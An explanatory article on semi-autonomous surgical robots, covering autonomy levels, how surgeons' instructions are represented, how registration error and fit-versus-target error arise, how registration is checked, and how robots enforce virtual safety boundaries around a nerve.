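# The gap between a surgeon's intent and the behaviour of a semi-autonomous surgical robot

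## How a surgeon instructs a semi-autonomous robot

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves an instrument used on a patient. Most copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, but some are semi-autonomous. Under a surgeon's supervision, a semi-autonomous robot carries out part of the operation itself, or guides or limits the surgeon's movements. It may mill a cavity in a thigh bone to fit an implant, cut away prostate tissue with a water jet, or resist the surgeon's hand when a saw comes too close to soft tissue.

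The surgeon supplies a plan, a limit or a setting, and software turns it into movement. Where the instrument goes therefore depends on both the surgeon's instruction and the manufacturer's choices about how the software reads, stores and carries out that instruction. The surgeon often has no way to inspect those choices.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually describe how much a robot does by itself on a six-step scale, from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy). Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the scale in 2017. According to *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, they took the idea from the car industry's levels of automated driving. A technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, makes a finer division by splitting a machine's work into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment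 in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists these as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Roughly, a robot moves up the scale as it takes over more of the four.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the scale to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 distinct robots.

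| Level | What the surgeon does | What the robot does | Example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Everything | Nothing; there is no robot | Conventional surgery | Outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | Controls every movement continuously | Filters tremor, guides or constrains the hand | da Vinci | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Supplies the details of a task and starts it | Executes a preprogrammed task | AquaBeam | 4 |
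| 3, conditional autonomy | Chooses or revises a plan | Proposes plans for the patient, then executes the approved one | TSolution One | 3 |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Approves the plan and supervises | Selects the best plan, executes it and adjusts it | None cleared | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | May supervise | Plans and performs the whole procedure | None | 0 |

With Intuitive's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments follow the surgeon's hand movements. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map made with a camera and ultrasound. TSolution One's planning software designs the bone cuts for a hip or knee replacement, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutter.

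Only research systems go beyond Level 3. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists two under autonomous surgery, without assigning either a level: the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which has joined sections of pig intestine, and the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), which has worked on gallbladder removal in pig tissue outside the body. Nobody has built a Level 5 robot, according to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*.

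The counts need careful interpretation because one researcher did the screening and each robot received the level of its most advanced feature. Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, is at Level 2, but the automated feature the review lists for it controls the camera, not the surgical instruments. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data, although those 19 include all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2.

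Authors also disagree about which level the same robot belongs to. Attanasio and colleagues put da Vinci at Level 0, as does *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems there too. Lee and colleagues place every hand-controlled robot one level higher, mostly because they define Level 0 as having no robot at all. Bone milling from an approved plan is Level 3 in their review and Level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*, which gives more weight to the robot cutting without the surgeon's hand. A timeline in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* even puts da Vinci at Level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at Level 2 for the first tongue-base operations in 2005. A level therefore shows roughly who does what, but it is a poor guide to how a given robot will respond to a given instruction.

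### The market in late 2026

Hand-controlled robots still dominate. Intuitive (2026), the market leader, counted 12,094 installed da Vinci systems at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year before. Its competitors are introducing similar robots, which a surgeon controls from a console. Johnson & Johnson received US authorisation for its Ottava robot in July, as Reuters reported in *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). In November, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot for general surgery as well as urology. Intuitive (2026) set out five layers of artificial intelligence for surgery in July, with "supervised autonomy" as the last and longest-term.

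Orthopaedics is further along, partly because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. TMINI, a handheld knee robot from THINK Surgical that the 2024 review placed at Level 2, is still on sale. In October, Zimmer Biomet and THINK Surgical (2026) extended their distribution agreement for it by several years. Zimmer Biomet, which makes joint implants, has also bought Monogram Technologies. The FDA cleared Monogram's semi-autonomous knee robot in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet (2026) said in February that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" version is in clinical trials.

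"Fully autonomous" has a narrower meaning there than on the six-step scale. According to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*, the surgeon controls the cutting with a foot pedal, and the robot follows bone cuts planned on a computed tomography (CT) scan. That is Level 2 or 3 under Lee and colleagues' definitions. TSolution One, which mills bone automatically, has had clearance since 2015.

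The FDA's terminology is also changing. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, the surgeon controls them directly and continuously. But undated slides by FDA staff list surgical robots with "autonomous assistance features" as an example of an autonomous medical device. In September 2026 the agency published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely.

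### How surgeons express what they want

A surgeon can instruct a semi-autonomous robot in several ways, often within a single operation. The most detailed instruction is a plan drawn on a scan, either by the surgeon or by the software. For example, Mona Lisa 2.0, a robot for prostate biopsies, proposes needle targets and lets the surgeon change them. The surgeon then gives the instruction partly by approving the proposal, so anything they overlook in it becomes part of the instruction.

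A virtual boundary is a software-defined limit that the instrument is meant not to cross. The Monogram robot uses the CT scan to set such limits around the soft tissue of the knee. Unlike a plan, which specifies where the tool should go, a boundary only marks areas to avoid, so the surgeon's hand or the planning software still determines the path.

In laser eye surgery, the surgeon gives much of the instruction through numerical settings. *Surgery 4.0* explains that once the surgeon has entered the parameters and docked the eye to the machine, the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Settings can also record a surgeon's habits. In October Zimmer Biomet (2026) described a version of its ROSA knee robot that builds plans from the patient's anatomy and the surgeon's "knee-balancing preferences". If the software keeps these preferences from one patient to the next,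 the surgeon may have given part of the instruction for an operation months before it.

The surgeon may also choose a mode, which determines what effect a given input has. CorPath GRX, a robot for steering wires and catheters through blood vessels, has a joystick, a touch screen and a set of automated movements. Selecting one of those movements is itself an instruction. The foot pedal on the autonomous version of Monogram's robot is an extreme case, since one press tells the robot to carry out a whole stored plan.

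Software interprets even a surgeon's hand movements, which seem the most direct form of instruction. A robot that filters tremor has to separate intended movement from unintended movement. TMINI automatically compensates for movement of the hand that holds it, so the same hand is both a source of instructions and a disturbance to correct. Senhance also responds to eye movements, with a camera that can follow the surgeon's gaze.

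Surgical robots have taken spoken commands for decades. AESOP, a voice-controlled robotic arm that held the camera, became the first surgical robot with FDA clearance in 1993 (1994 in some accounts). Researchers now connect speech to learned policies, which are models trained on data to map images and instructions to robot movements. Such a model must infer far more from an ordinary sentence than from a coordinate.

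### From the surgeon's mind to the instrument

Suppose a surgeon tells the robot to remove bone close to a nerve but to stay 2 mm from the nerve. Seven links connect the surgeon's intent to the robot's cut.

1. *Intent.* The surgeon wants the bone gone and the nerve working afterwards. The 2 mm is already a translation of that wish into a distance.
2. *Expressed instruction.* On the scan, the surgeon marks the bone to remove, outlines the nerve and enters the number 2 in a field for the margin.
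3. *Machine representation.* The software stores the nerve as a surface, a line or a block of image points, and computes a forbidden zone around it.
4. *Registration.* A further program computes the transformation that maps positions on the scan to positions in the patient and the robot's workspace. If the transformation is off by a millimetre, so is the forbidden zone.
5. *Controller.* This software compares the position of the tool with the zone, over and over, and turns the desired motion or force into motor commands.
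6. *Motion.* The arm moves and the cutter meets bone. The bone pushes back, the arm bends slightly, and the path of the tool departs a little from the commanded one.
7. *Feedback.* A screen, a sound or a resistance in the hand informs the surgeon, who carries on, corrects or stops.

Signals travel around this loop continuously when the robot follows the surgeon's hand. If the robot instead mills from an approved plan, most of the instruction passes through the first three links before the operation begins, and the surgeon then watches during the operation.

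A navigation screen may not reveal a registration error. It usually shows the tool where the system computes it to be, and that computation depends on the same registration that placed the forbidden zone. If the registration has shifted, the tool and the nerve can look correctly spaced on the screen while the real distance is different.

### The intent gap

The intent gap is the difference between what the surgeon wants the robot to do and what it does. This is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Engineers study parts of the gap under separate names, such as registration error or mode confusion, and a common label is useful because the patient experiences only their combined effect. The gap can result from a malfunction, but it can also occur when every component works as designed.

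Manufacturers have begun to present a surgeon's intent as something a machine could understand. In November, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". The first condition in its definition is that the technology should "understand surgeon intent". In a footnote, the company describes Surgeon-Guided Autonomy as an aspirational framework, not a product. The systems surgeons can use today start from the surgeon's expressed instruction and have no independent access to the intent behind it.

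Engineers distinguish two checks that apply to the gap. Verification tests whether the system does what its instruction or specification states, and validation tests whether that instruction or specification matches what the surgeon wants. Either can fail alone. If the surgeon outlines the nerve correctly and 2 mm is the right margin, but a controller fault lets the cutter run a millimetre into the forbidden zone, the instruction is valid but verification fails. If the surgeon instead mistakes a small blood vessel for the nerve and outlines that, the robot may keep exactly 2 mm from the vessel and still cut the nerve. Verification then succeeds, but validation fails. An accurate record of tool positions would reveal the first error but not the second.

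Lee and colleagues point out that current Level 2 and Level 3 systems limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. They think this may be adequate for today's robots but may not be for more autonomous ones. Even with today's robots, though, the surgeon reviews the plan as it appears on screen, which may not show how the robot will interpret it.

### The same instruction on two robots

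A robot's behaviour is implementation-dependent when it depends on how the particular system is built and set up as well as on the surgeon's instruction. For example, two manufacturers can each build a robot that follows the instruction "stay 2 mm from the nerve" and verify it against their own specification, yet the two robots can leave different amounts of bone.

This problem can also arise with robots that do not make their own plans. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic behaviour, which is completely predictable and adapts only slightly to conditions, from autonomous behaviour, in which the machine makes new plans as conditions change. A bone-milling robot that repeats a stored path is automatic. Its behaviour is predictable to someone who knows the stored rules and parameters, but the surgeon may not know them. Public documents do not always provide this information. Lee and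 colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine-learning features that the FDA's summary documents did not mention, though the study did not investigate why.

Attanasio and colleagues write that because da Vinci's instruments exactly replicate the surgeon's movements, Intuitive has been able to claim that the surgeon is wholly responsible unless the machine has a technical failure. That argument is harder to make for a robot that fills in part of the instruction itself.

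The 2 mm sentence can leave a lot to fill in, starting with the point on the tool from which to measure. A bone cutter often ends in a round bur. If the software tracks the centre of a bur of radius *r* and keeps it at a distance *d* from the nerve, the clearance between metal and nerve is *d* − *r*. With a bur 4 mm across and a margin of 2 mm, the clearance is zero, so the bur touches the nerve even though the robot stays within the limit. A robot that measures from the edge of the bur leaves the full 2 mm.

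The nerve end of the measurement is just as loosely defined. If the software stores the nerve as a line through its middle and measures from that line, the true margin is smaller than the measured one by half the nerve's thickness. The direction of measurement also matters, because a scan is a stack of flat slices and a nerve may run through them at a slant. If the software measures the margin within each slice, and the nerve leans 45 degrees from the perpendicular, a point 2 mm away in the direction of the lean is only 2 × cos 45°, or about 1.4 mm, from the nerve.

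The instruction "Stay 2 mm away" also leaves open what the robot does at the limit. It might stop completely, switch off the cutter but let the arm move, or resist with a force the surgeon can overcome. A surgeon who expects a rigid stop will push differently against that resistance than one who knows it gives way.

Finally, "the nerve" could mean the nerve on the scan or the nerve as it lies now. The scan may be days old, and the surgeon has since positioned the patient, opened the tissue and perhaps pulled the nerve aside. A robot that relies only on the scan will protect the area where the nerve was when the scan was taken.

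## From a plan on a scan to a position in the patient

A position on a CT scan is given by three numbers measured from a corner of the image. The robot measures from a different place, usually its own base or a tracking camera, and the patient lies wherever the staff have positioned them. Registration links these coordinate systems, and the robot depends on it to locate everything the surgeon drew on the scan, including the 2 mm margin around the nerve, in the patient.

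According to *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026), human surgeons recognise subtle misalignments from experience and compensate for them, but current robots typically carry out the plan without any independent check that the registration is valid.

### Matching the scan to the patient

The classic method uses a handful of points, called fiducials, that can be found on both the scan and the patient. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* explains that they can be markers attached to the patient or anatomical landmarks. A person or a program marks the centre of each one on the scan. The method works only if the markers stay in place until the operation. A screw in the skull normally does, but a sticker moves with the skin.

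In the operating room, the surgeon touches the same points in turn with a camera-tracked pointer. The software then pairs each position from the scan with the corresponding position on the patient. Both sets of positions are imperfect, because the image is slightly blurred and the tip of the pointer rarely sits exactly at a marker's centre. The distance between a marker's recorded position and its true one is the localisation error.

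The software then looks for the rigid transformation that brings the two lists closest together. A rigid transformation is a rotation plus a shift, and it leaves the distance between any two points unchanged. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, sets out the standard calculation:

1. Subtract the average position from each list, so that both sets of points are centred on the same origin.
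2. Find the rotation that makes the sum of the squared distances between paired points as small as possible. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, gives it directly.
3. Rule out mirror images. A reflection can sometimes fit the markers better than any true rotation while throwing the targets far off.
4. Compute the shift that carries the rotated centre of the scan points onto the centre of the patient points.

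The whole calculation takes six lines of code. If the localisation errors are random and normally distributed, with the same typical size at every marker and in every direction, the answer is also the most probable transformation given the measurements.

A rigid transformation can turn and shift the scan, but it cannot bend it. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration (2001)* names neurosurgery, hip surgery and spine surgery as fields where the anatomy is rigid enough. In spine surgery, each vertebra keeps its shape, but the spine bends between vertebrae, so a scan taken with the patient lying face up may not match the spine when the patient is face down. In neurosurgery, the skull is rigid, but the brain sags once the surgeon opens the skull. In the nerve example, if the markers sit on bone, the registration could be right for the bone but wrong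 for the nerve beside it.

Some programs bend the scan to follow soft tissue, which makes their errors harder to estimate. *Comparison of physics-based deformable registration methods for image-guided neurosurgery* lists this as an open problem. Its evaluation relied on experts, who make mistakes, and on an automatic comparison of edges in the images, which gives only an upper bound on the error.

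Other systems match surfaces instead of points. The surgeon sweeps the pointer over the exposed organ or bone, and the software has to work out which part of the scanned surface each measurement belongs to. A common method, iterative closest point, starts from a rough guess at the alignment. It pairs each measured point with the nearest point on the scanned surface, computes a rigid fit, and repeats until the fit stops improving. But it can stop at a wrong answer, especially on a smooth, rounded surface that fits almost as well after a small turn. In *The Image-to-Physical Liver Registration Sparse Data Challenge*, researchers ran a simple version of the method on livers, inspected every result by eye, and started again from a new guess when one looked unsatisfactory, so the transformation depended partly on their visual judgement.

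*SurgNavAR (2026)*, a test of navigation with augmented-reality headsets, shows how much the choice of alignment method matters. Participants aligned a virtual model with a dummy head and a dummy torso, either by matching points or by moving the model by hand until it looked right. The average error with manual alignment was more than twice that of point matching on the head and about three times as large on the torso. Manual alignment also took around seven minutes, compared with two and a half to three and a half for point matching.

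Once the fit is complete, tracking has to keep it valid when the patient moves, for example because they breathe or someone shifts the table. Staff attach a reference marker to the patient, often to a bone or a head clamp, and a camera follows both the marker and the instrument. When the marker moves, the software moves the plan with it.

Shifting the plan when the reference marker moves is right only if the patient moved too. If an assistant's elbow pushes the marker 3 mm to one side while the patient lies still, the plan also shifts by 3 mm. Twisting the marker can do more harm than pushing it. If the marker turns by one degree and the nerve lies 150 mm away, the planned position of the nerve moves by 150 × tan 1°, or about 2.6 mm, which is more than the whole margin. The registration score on the screen does not change, because the software computed it before the knock.

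### Fit error and target error

After the fit, the paired points do not coincide exactly. The root-mean-square distance between them is the fiducial registration error, or fit error for short, and navigation systems typically display this number or something close to it. Target registration error is the distance between where registration places a target and where the target is. The surgeon needs to know the target error but usually cannot measure it, because the target lies inside the patient.

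Measuring the target error requires a point that was not used in the fit and whose true position is known. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a test of spinal navigation, computed the fit error from five markers and the target error from three other points on the same frame, whose positions were known from its design. The target error at a nerve can't be measured this way, because no design gives the nerve's true position.

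What engineers can do is predict the typical target error from the localisation error. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, worked out an approximate formula for it. In his slides, Fitzpatrick sets this beside a simpler formula for the fit error:

FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × FLE²

TRE² = (FLE²/*N*) × [1 + ⅓ × (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

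The symbols have these meanings:

- FLE² is the average squared localisation error of a marker.
- FRE² is the squared fit error to expect, averaged over many registrations with the same set-up.
- TRE² is the squared target error to expect at one particular target, averaged in the same way.
- *N* is the number of markers.
- The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the principal axes of the marker arrangement. These are three perpendicular lines through the centre of the markers, and they follow the directions in which the markers spread out most and least.
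- *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances from the target to each axis.
- *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the root-mean-square distances of the markers from each axis, so they measure how widely the markers spread.

The formula for fit error follows from counting coordinates and adjustable numbers. *N* markers supply 3*N* measured coordinates, and a rigid transformation has six adjustable numbers, three for rotation and three for shift. Choosing those six numbers to give the best fit absorbs 6/(3*N*) of the squared error, leaving 1 − 2/*N* of it in the displayed fit error. With four markers, half the squared error is absorbed into the transformation, which then misplaces the target.

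In the formula for target error, FLE²/*N* is the contribution from error in the shift, and averaging over more markers reduces it. The rest comes from error in the rotation. A slight error of angle displaces a target very little near the centre of the markers, but the displacement grows with distance from the centre.

Suppose four markers sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with 100 mm edges, and the localisation error is 1 mm. Then *f* is 50 mm for every axis. The expected fit error is √(1 − 2/4), or about 0.71 mm, regardless of where the nerve is.

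If the nerve lies on the third axis, 100 mm from the centre of the markers, it is 100 mm from each of the other two axes and 0 mm from the third. The squared target error is then ¼ × [1 + ⅓ × (4 + 4 + 0)], or about 0.92, so the target error is about 0.96 mm. At 200 mm from the centre, each 4 becomes 16 and the target error rises to about 1.71 mm.

| Where the nerve lies | Fit error to expect | Target error to expect |
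|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the markers | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm |
| On one axis, 100 mm from the centre | 0.71 mm | 0.96 mm |
| On one axis, 200 mm from the centre | 0.71 mm | 1.71 mm |

These are typical values, and the error in a particular operation can be smaller or larger. At 200 mm, the typical error alone is nearly as large as the 2 mm margin.

Surgeons can control how the markers are arranged. In a published comment that Fitzpatrick reproduces, the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett reduced the mathematics to practical rules: avoid placing markers in a line, use more of them, keep them far apart and centre them on the target. Spreading markers out can help more than adding to their number. For the nerve at 200 mm, eight markers with the same spread would reduce the error from 1.71 mm to about 1.21 mm, whereas four markers with twice the spread would reduce it to 0.96 mm.

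Errors of around a millimetre are realistic, though they took years to reach. According to Fitzpatrick, a Dartmouth group that built an early navigation system in 1986 aimed for an error of 1 mm but got 5 mm. In a trial with 102 patients in the mid-1990s, his own group at Vanderbilt University used markers implanted in the skull and brought the average error below 1 mm.

The formulas require localisation errors to have the same typical size at every marker and in every direction, but a tracking camera often measures depth less accurately than sideways position. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, extended the theory to errors that vary from marker to marker and with direction. Such extensions don't help if the tissue has moved since the scan, because even an excellent fit can then misplace the target. Shamir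 and Joskowicz (2009), in *Worst-case analysis of target localization errors in fiducial-based rigid body registration*, note that clinicians have seen large discrepancies between fit error and target error.

### Why a good fit does not confirm accuracy at the nerve

If the screen usually shows a fit error of about 0.7 mm and today shows 0.4 mm, the lower number is no reason to trust the registration more or to cut closer to the nerve. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proves that, for a given system with normally distributed localisation error, fit error and target error are statistically independent, at least to a first-order approximation. Simulations without the approximation supported this. In one, described in Fitzpatrick's later slides, four markers sat on top of the head, the target lay near the base of the skull, and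 the localisation error was 1 mm. Over 100,000 registrations, the correlation between the two errors was 0.004.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all four markers are stickers on the scalp, and the scalp slides 2 mm to the left between the scan and the operation. The stickers stay the same distance from one another, so a rigid transformation can match them with zero fit error, yet every target inside the skull is 2 mm out of place.

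The fit at a single marker can mislead as well. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had already found in 1998 that registration accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best. A marker far from the others strongly affects the rotation, so the fit follows it closely, including its error. For similar reasons, discarding the marker with the worst fit tends to increase the error at the target. When Fitzpatrick simulated this over 1,000 registrations, the average fit error went down and the average target error went up. He had no general proof, but every simulation gave the same result. StealthStation, a navigation system made by Medtronic, nevertheless labelled the worst-fitting marker "Marginal", which he took as a suggestion to drop it.

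Fit error still has two uses. A value far above the usual range is a warning that a marker has moved or the equipment is faulty, and the surgeon should then distrust the system. Averaged over many registrations, fit error also lets engineers estimate a system's localisation error and, from that, its typical target error. This second use may explain why people believe fit error and target error are linked. In pooled results from systems with different localisation errors, the two rise together because both are larger in the poorer systems. That helps a hospital compare systems, but it doesn't help a surgeon decide whether today's patient has a better registration than yesterday's.

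### How well people judge an alignment

If the score is not enough to confirm the registration, a person can judge the alignment by eye. Researchers have tested this mostly on 2D/3D registration, which matches X-ray images taken during the operation to a three-dimensional scan taken earlier. A typical program estimates the bone's position, computes the X-ray the scan would produce at that position, compares it with the real one and adjusts the estimate. According to *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions*, many image-guided navigation systems depend on 2D/3D registration.

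X-ray images are hard to judge because they are flat. A bone can move towards or away from the X-ray source with little change in the picture, and neighbouring vertebrae look much alike. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* cites survey evidence that nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons have operated on the wrong vertebra at least once.

A group at Johns Hopkins University, including Sue Min Cho and Mathias Unberath, has run a series of experiments on whether people notice a bad alignment. In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) varied how the screen displayed the alignment of a pelvis and found that the display affected people's judgements. Participants told large errors from small ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking,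 according to the group's later review.

The setting might have been part of the problem, since a volunteer at a desk has little reason to be careful. In *Feeling the Stakes* (2025), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this. They recruited 21 volunteers from a university and analysed the results of 18, nine of whom did the task in an office and nine in a mock operating room. After a practice session, each person judged six alignments of a single vertebra for an operation that requires inserting a needle into the bone. Whenever someone in the mock operating room accepted an alignment, a real robot arm moved as if to insert the needle.

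The robot made people more careful. Participants in the mock operating room clicked to inspect the overlay about twice as often as those in the office (11.0 clicks on average against 5.5), felt that their decisions had more impact and reported a larger rise in workload. But their accuracy was 73%, against 70% in the office, a difference well within chance. Although the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit with nine people in each group, it gives little reason to hope that surgeons will spot bad registrations simply because more is at stake. The participants were not surgeons, though, and experience might help.

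Cho, Taylor and Unberath found in *Misjudging the Machine* a statistical link (p = 0.016) between errors in judging a registration and how many times the person's gaze came to rest on the images. A system that tracked the gaze of whoever checks the registration might one day flag a doubtful approval.

### Handing the check to software

Software can also check the registration. In their review, Cho and colleagues describe a 2015 program that both registered X-rays to scans and verified the result. It depended on restrictive assumptions and failed in over 6% of cases even in its intended application.

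A more recent attempt pairs software with a person. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, used scans and X-rays of five cadaver pelvises, plus simulated X-rays. They ran a registration program 100 times on each image from different starting positions. They counted a result as acceptable if its average target error was below 2 mm, and trained a model to accept or reject results. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 registrations in each of several conditions. The researchers weighted the scores to match the mix of cases in the full test set.

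| Who judged the registration | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People who saw the model's verdict | 71% |
| People who saw the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The model alone | 76% |

The model improved people's performance, but they did no better with its help than the model did alone. They did well when its output was right and often accepted it when it was wrong. The explanations were a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the output and a statistical signal of whether the model was certain. They raised people's trust in the model but not their overall accuracy, although with five participants the difference of three percentage points in accuracy means little.

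The 76% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because about 72% of the registrations in the test set were bad. A checker that rejected every one would have been right 72% of the time, but no operation could ever start. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. The dangerous mistake is to accept a bad registration, because the robot then acts on it. The model made that mistake in 18.8% of all cases, and only 58% of the registrations it accepted were within 2 mm.

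The 2 mm limit was itself a choice, and Cho and colleagues note that spine procedures can require limits anywhere from 0.0 to 3.8 mm, depending on the location. A registration that passes a 2 mm check may therefore be too inaccurate for the place where the surgeon is about to drill. *SAGES's Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, adds that current regulatory frameworks have no standard measures of registration performance.

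### Displaying the uncertainty

A registration can be good in one place and poor in another, but a single accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show where. The formula for target error gives the expected error at each point. Points with the same expected error form an egg-shaped surface around the centre of the markers, and surfaces farther out have larger errors. A navigation screen could shade the region where the expected error is below 1 mm, so the surgeon could see whether the nerve lies inside it.

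Fitzpatrick shows such zones on a dummy with four markers. The zone of good accuracy was small when somebody had located one marker badly, and it grew after they corrected the mistake. So the display can reveal a gross error. But if the software sizes the zone from that day's fit error, it will also enlarge the zone whenever that error happens to be low. The surgeon then sees the same uninformative score as a picture, which is more persuasive. Sizing the zone from the system's average performance would avoid this.

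Recent research has moved towards maps of this kind. The review by Cho and colleagues covers a 2025 study in which the group measured how closely several indicators of registration uncertainty tracked the actual accuracy of 2D/3D registration. Unlike the fit error, a useful indicator would have to be high for the particular patients whose registration is poor. The review also describes a 2025 study by Geshvadi and colleagues, who showed users how confidence in the registration varied across the surgical field as they removed a virtual brain tumour.

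In 2021 work described in the same review, Frisken and colleagues created "risk volumes" for the planning software to take into account in robotic brain surgery. These combined uncertainty about where the edges of structures lie on the scan with uncertainty about how far the brain is likely to shift. A risk volume around the nerve would be thicker wherever the nerve's position was less certain. The robot would then leave more bone there than the surgeon's 2 mm implies, and a surgeon who did not know about the extra thickness might mistake the extra bone for a fault.

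## How the same safety boundary behaves differently on different robots

Once registration has placed the forbidden zone around the nerve, the robot must keep the bur out of that zone. *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) describes how a virtual boundary does this by regulating motion differently in different directions. The surgeon can draw the bur away from the nerve or slide it alongside, but meets some kind of obstacle when moving it towards the nerve.

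Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, separate defining a boundary from enforcing it. The surgeon helps to define it by outlining the nerve and choosing the 2 mm margin. Manufacturers decide almost everything about how the robot enforces it, and their methods are quite different.

### Three ways to enforce a boundary

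A robot can imitate a spring. When the tool crosses the boundary, the motors push it back with a force that grows with depth:

*F* = *k* × *x*

Here *F* is the force, *x* is the distance past the boundary, and *k* is the stiffness, which the designers choose. If the surgeon pushes steadily, the tool comes to rest where the two forces balance, at *x* = *F*/*k*. Some overshoot is therefore part of the design. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007) explain in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* that a wall of this kind has no effect until the tool has penetrated it.

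According to Imperial College London's *robot assisted neurosurgery*, the college's engineers pioneered virtual boundaries in orthopaedics with Acrobot, the Active Constraint Robot. Its successor, the Signature Robot, pushes back against the surgeon's hand with a spring force and damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Stryker's Mako, a robot arm for knee and hip replacement, also pushes back, though it may use a different formula for the force. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* reports that Mako will also "counteract or simply stop the saw blade" when the surgeon is about to leave the permitted zone.

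The Steady-Hand Robot, which Johns Hopkins University developed for microsurgery, works on another principle. The surgeon and the robot hold the instrument together, and the arm is too stiff for the hand to move it directly. A sensor measures the surgeon's push, and the controller commands a velocity in proportion to it. At the boundary, the controller removes the part of that velocity that points into the forbidden zone:

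*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*) *n*, whenever *v* · *n* is greater than zero

In this formula, *v* is the velocity the surgeon asks for by pushing, *v*′ is the velocity the robot carries out, and *n* is an arrow of length one pointing straight into the forbidden zone. The product *v* · *n* is the speed towards the zone. The commanded speed towards the nerve is zero however hard the surgeon pushes, while movement along the boundary is unchanged.

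The tool can still cross the boundary slightly, because the controller checks its position only at intervals. If the tool is just short of the boundary at one check, it can keep moving until the next, so the overshoot is at most *x* = *s* × *T*, where *s* is the tool's speed towards the boundary and *T* is the sampling period, the time between checks. A more elaborate controller, described in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020), plans one step ahead. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the movement closest to the surgeon's command that ends outside the forbidden zone. In theory, this reduces the overshoot to zero.

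A handheld robot has no arm to hold the surgeon back, so NAVIO, a knee robot from Smith & Nephew that grew out of the Precision Freehand Sculptor, leaves the hand free and controls the bur instead. *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* describes two settings. "Exposure control" retracts the bur into a guard when the bur leaves the permitted zone, and "speed control" slows the bur and stops it at the zone's edge. NAVIO's successor, CORI, also interrupts cutting at the boundary.

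The bur keeps cutting until the camera has reported its position, the software has reacted and the motor has stopped. If this takes time *t* and the bur advances at speed *s*, the cut overshoots the boundary by *x* = *s* × *t*. The bur itself may go deeper than the cut, because speed control doesn't restrain the surgeon's hand, and a bur that has stopped spinning can still press on the nerve.

### The 2 mm margin on three robots

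Suppose three robots, one of each kind, receive the same outline of the nerve and the same instruction to stay 2 mm away. All three measure that distance from the edge of the bur. The values that follow are illustrative and do not describe any manufacturer's product.

The spring robot has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, so when the surgeon pushes with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, the tool overshoots the boundary by 1 mm. On the robot that removes velocity, the controller checks every millisecond, so a tool approaching at 10 mm per second overshoots by 0.01 mm. The handheld robot's bur takes 50 milliseconds to stop, so at the same approach speed it overshoots by 0.5 mm.

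Each robot would leave at least half of the margin intact if the forbidden zone were in the right place, but registration error can shift the zone. In the earlier example, with four markers and a nerve 200 mm from their centre, the typical error was 1.71 mm. In the worst direction, an error of that size lets the bur come 1.71 mm closer to the nerve than the screen shows.
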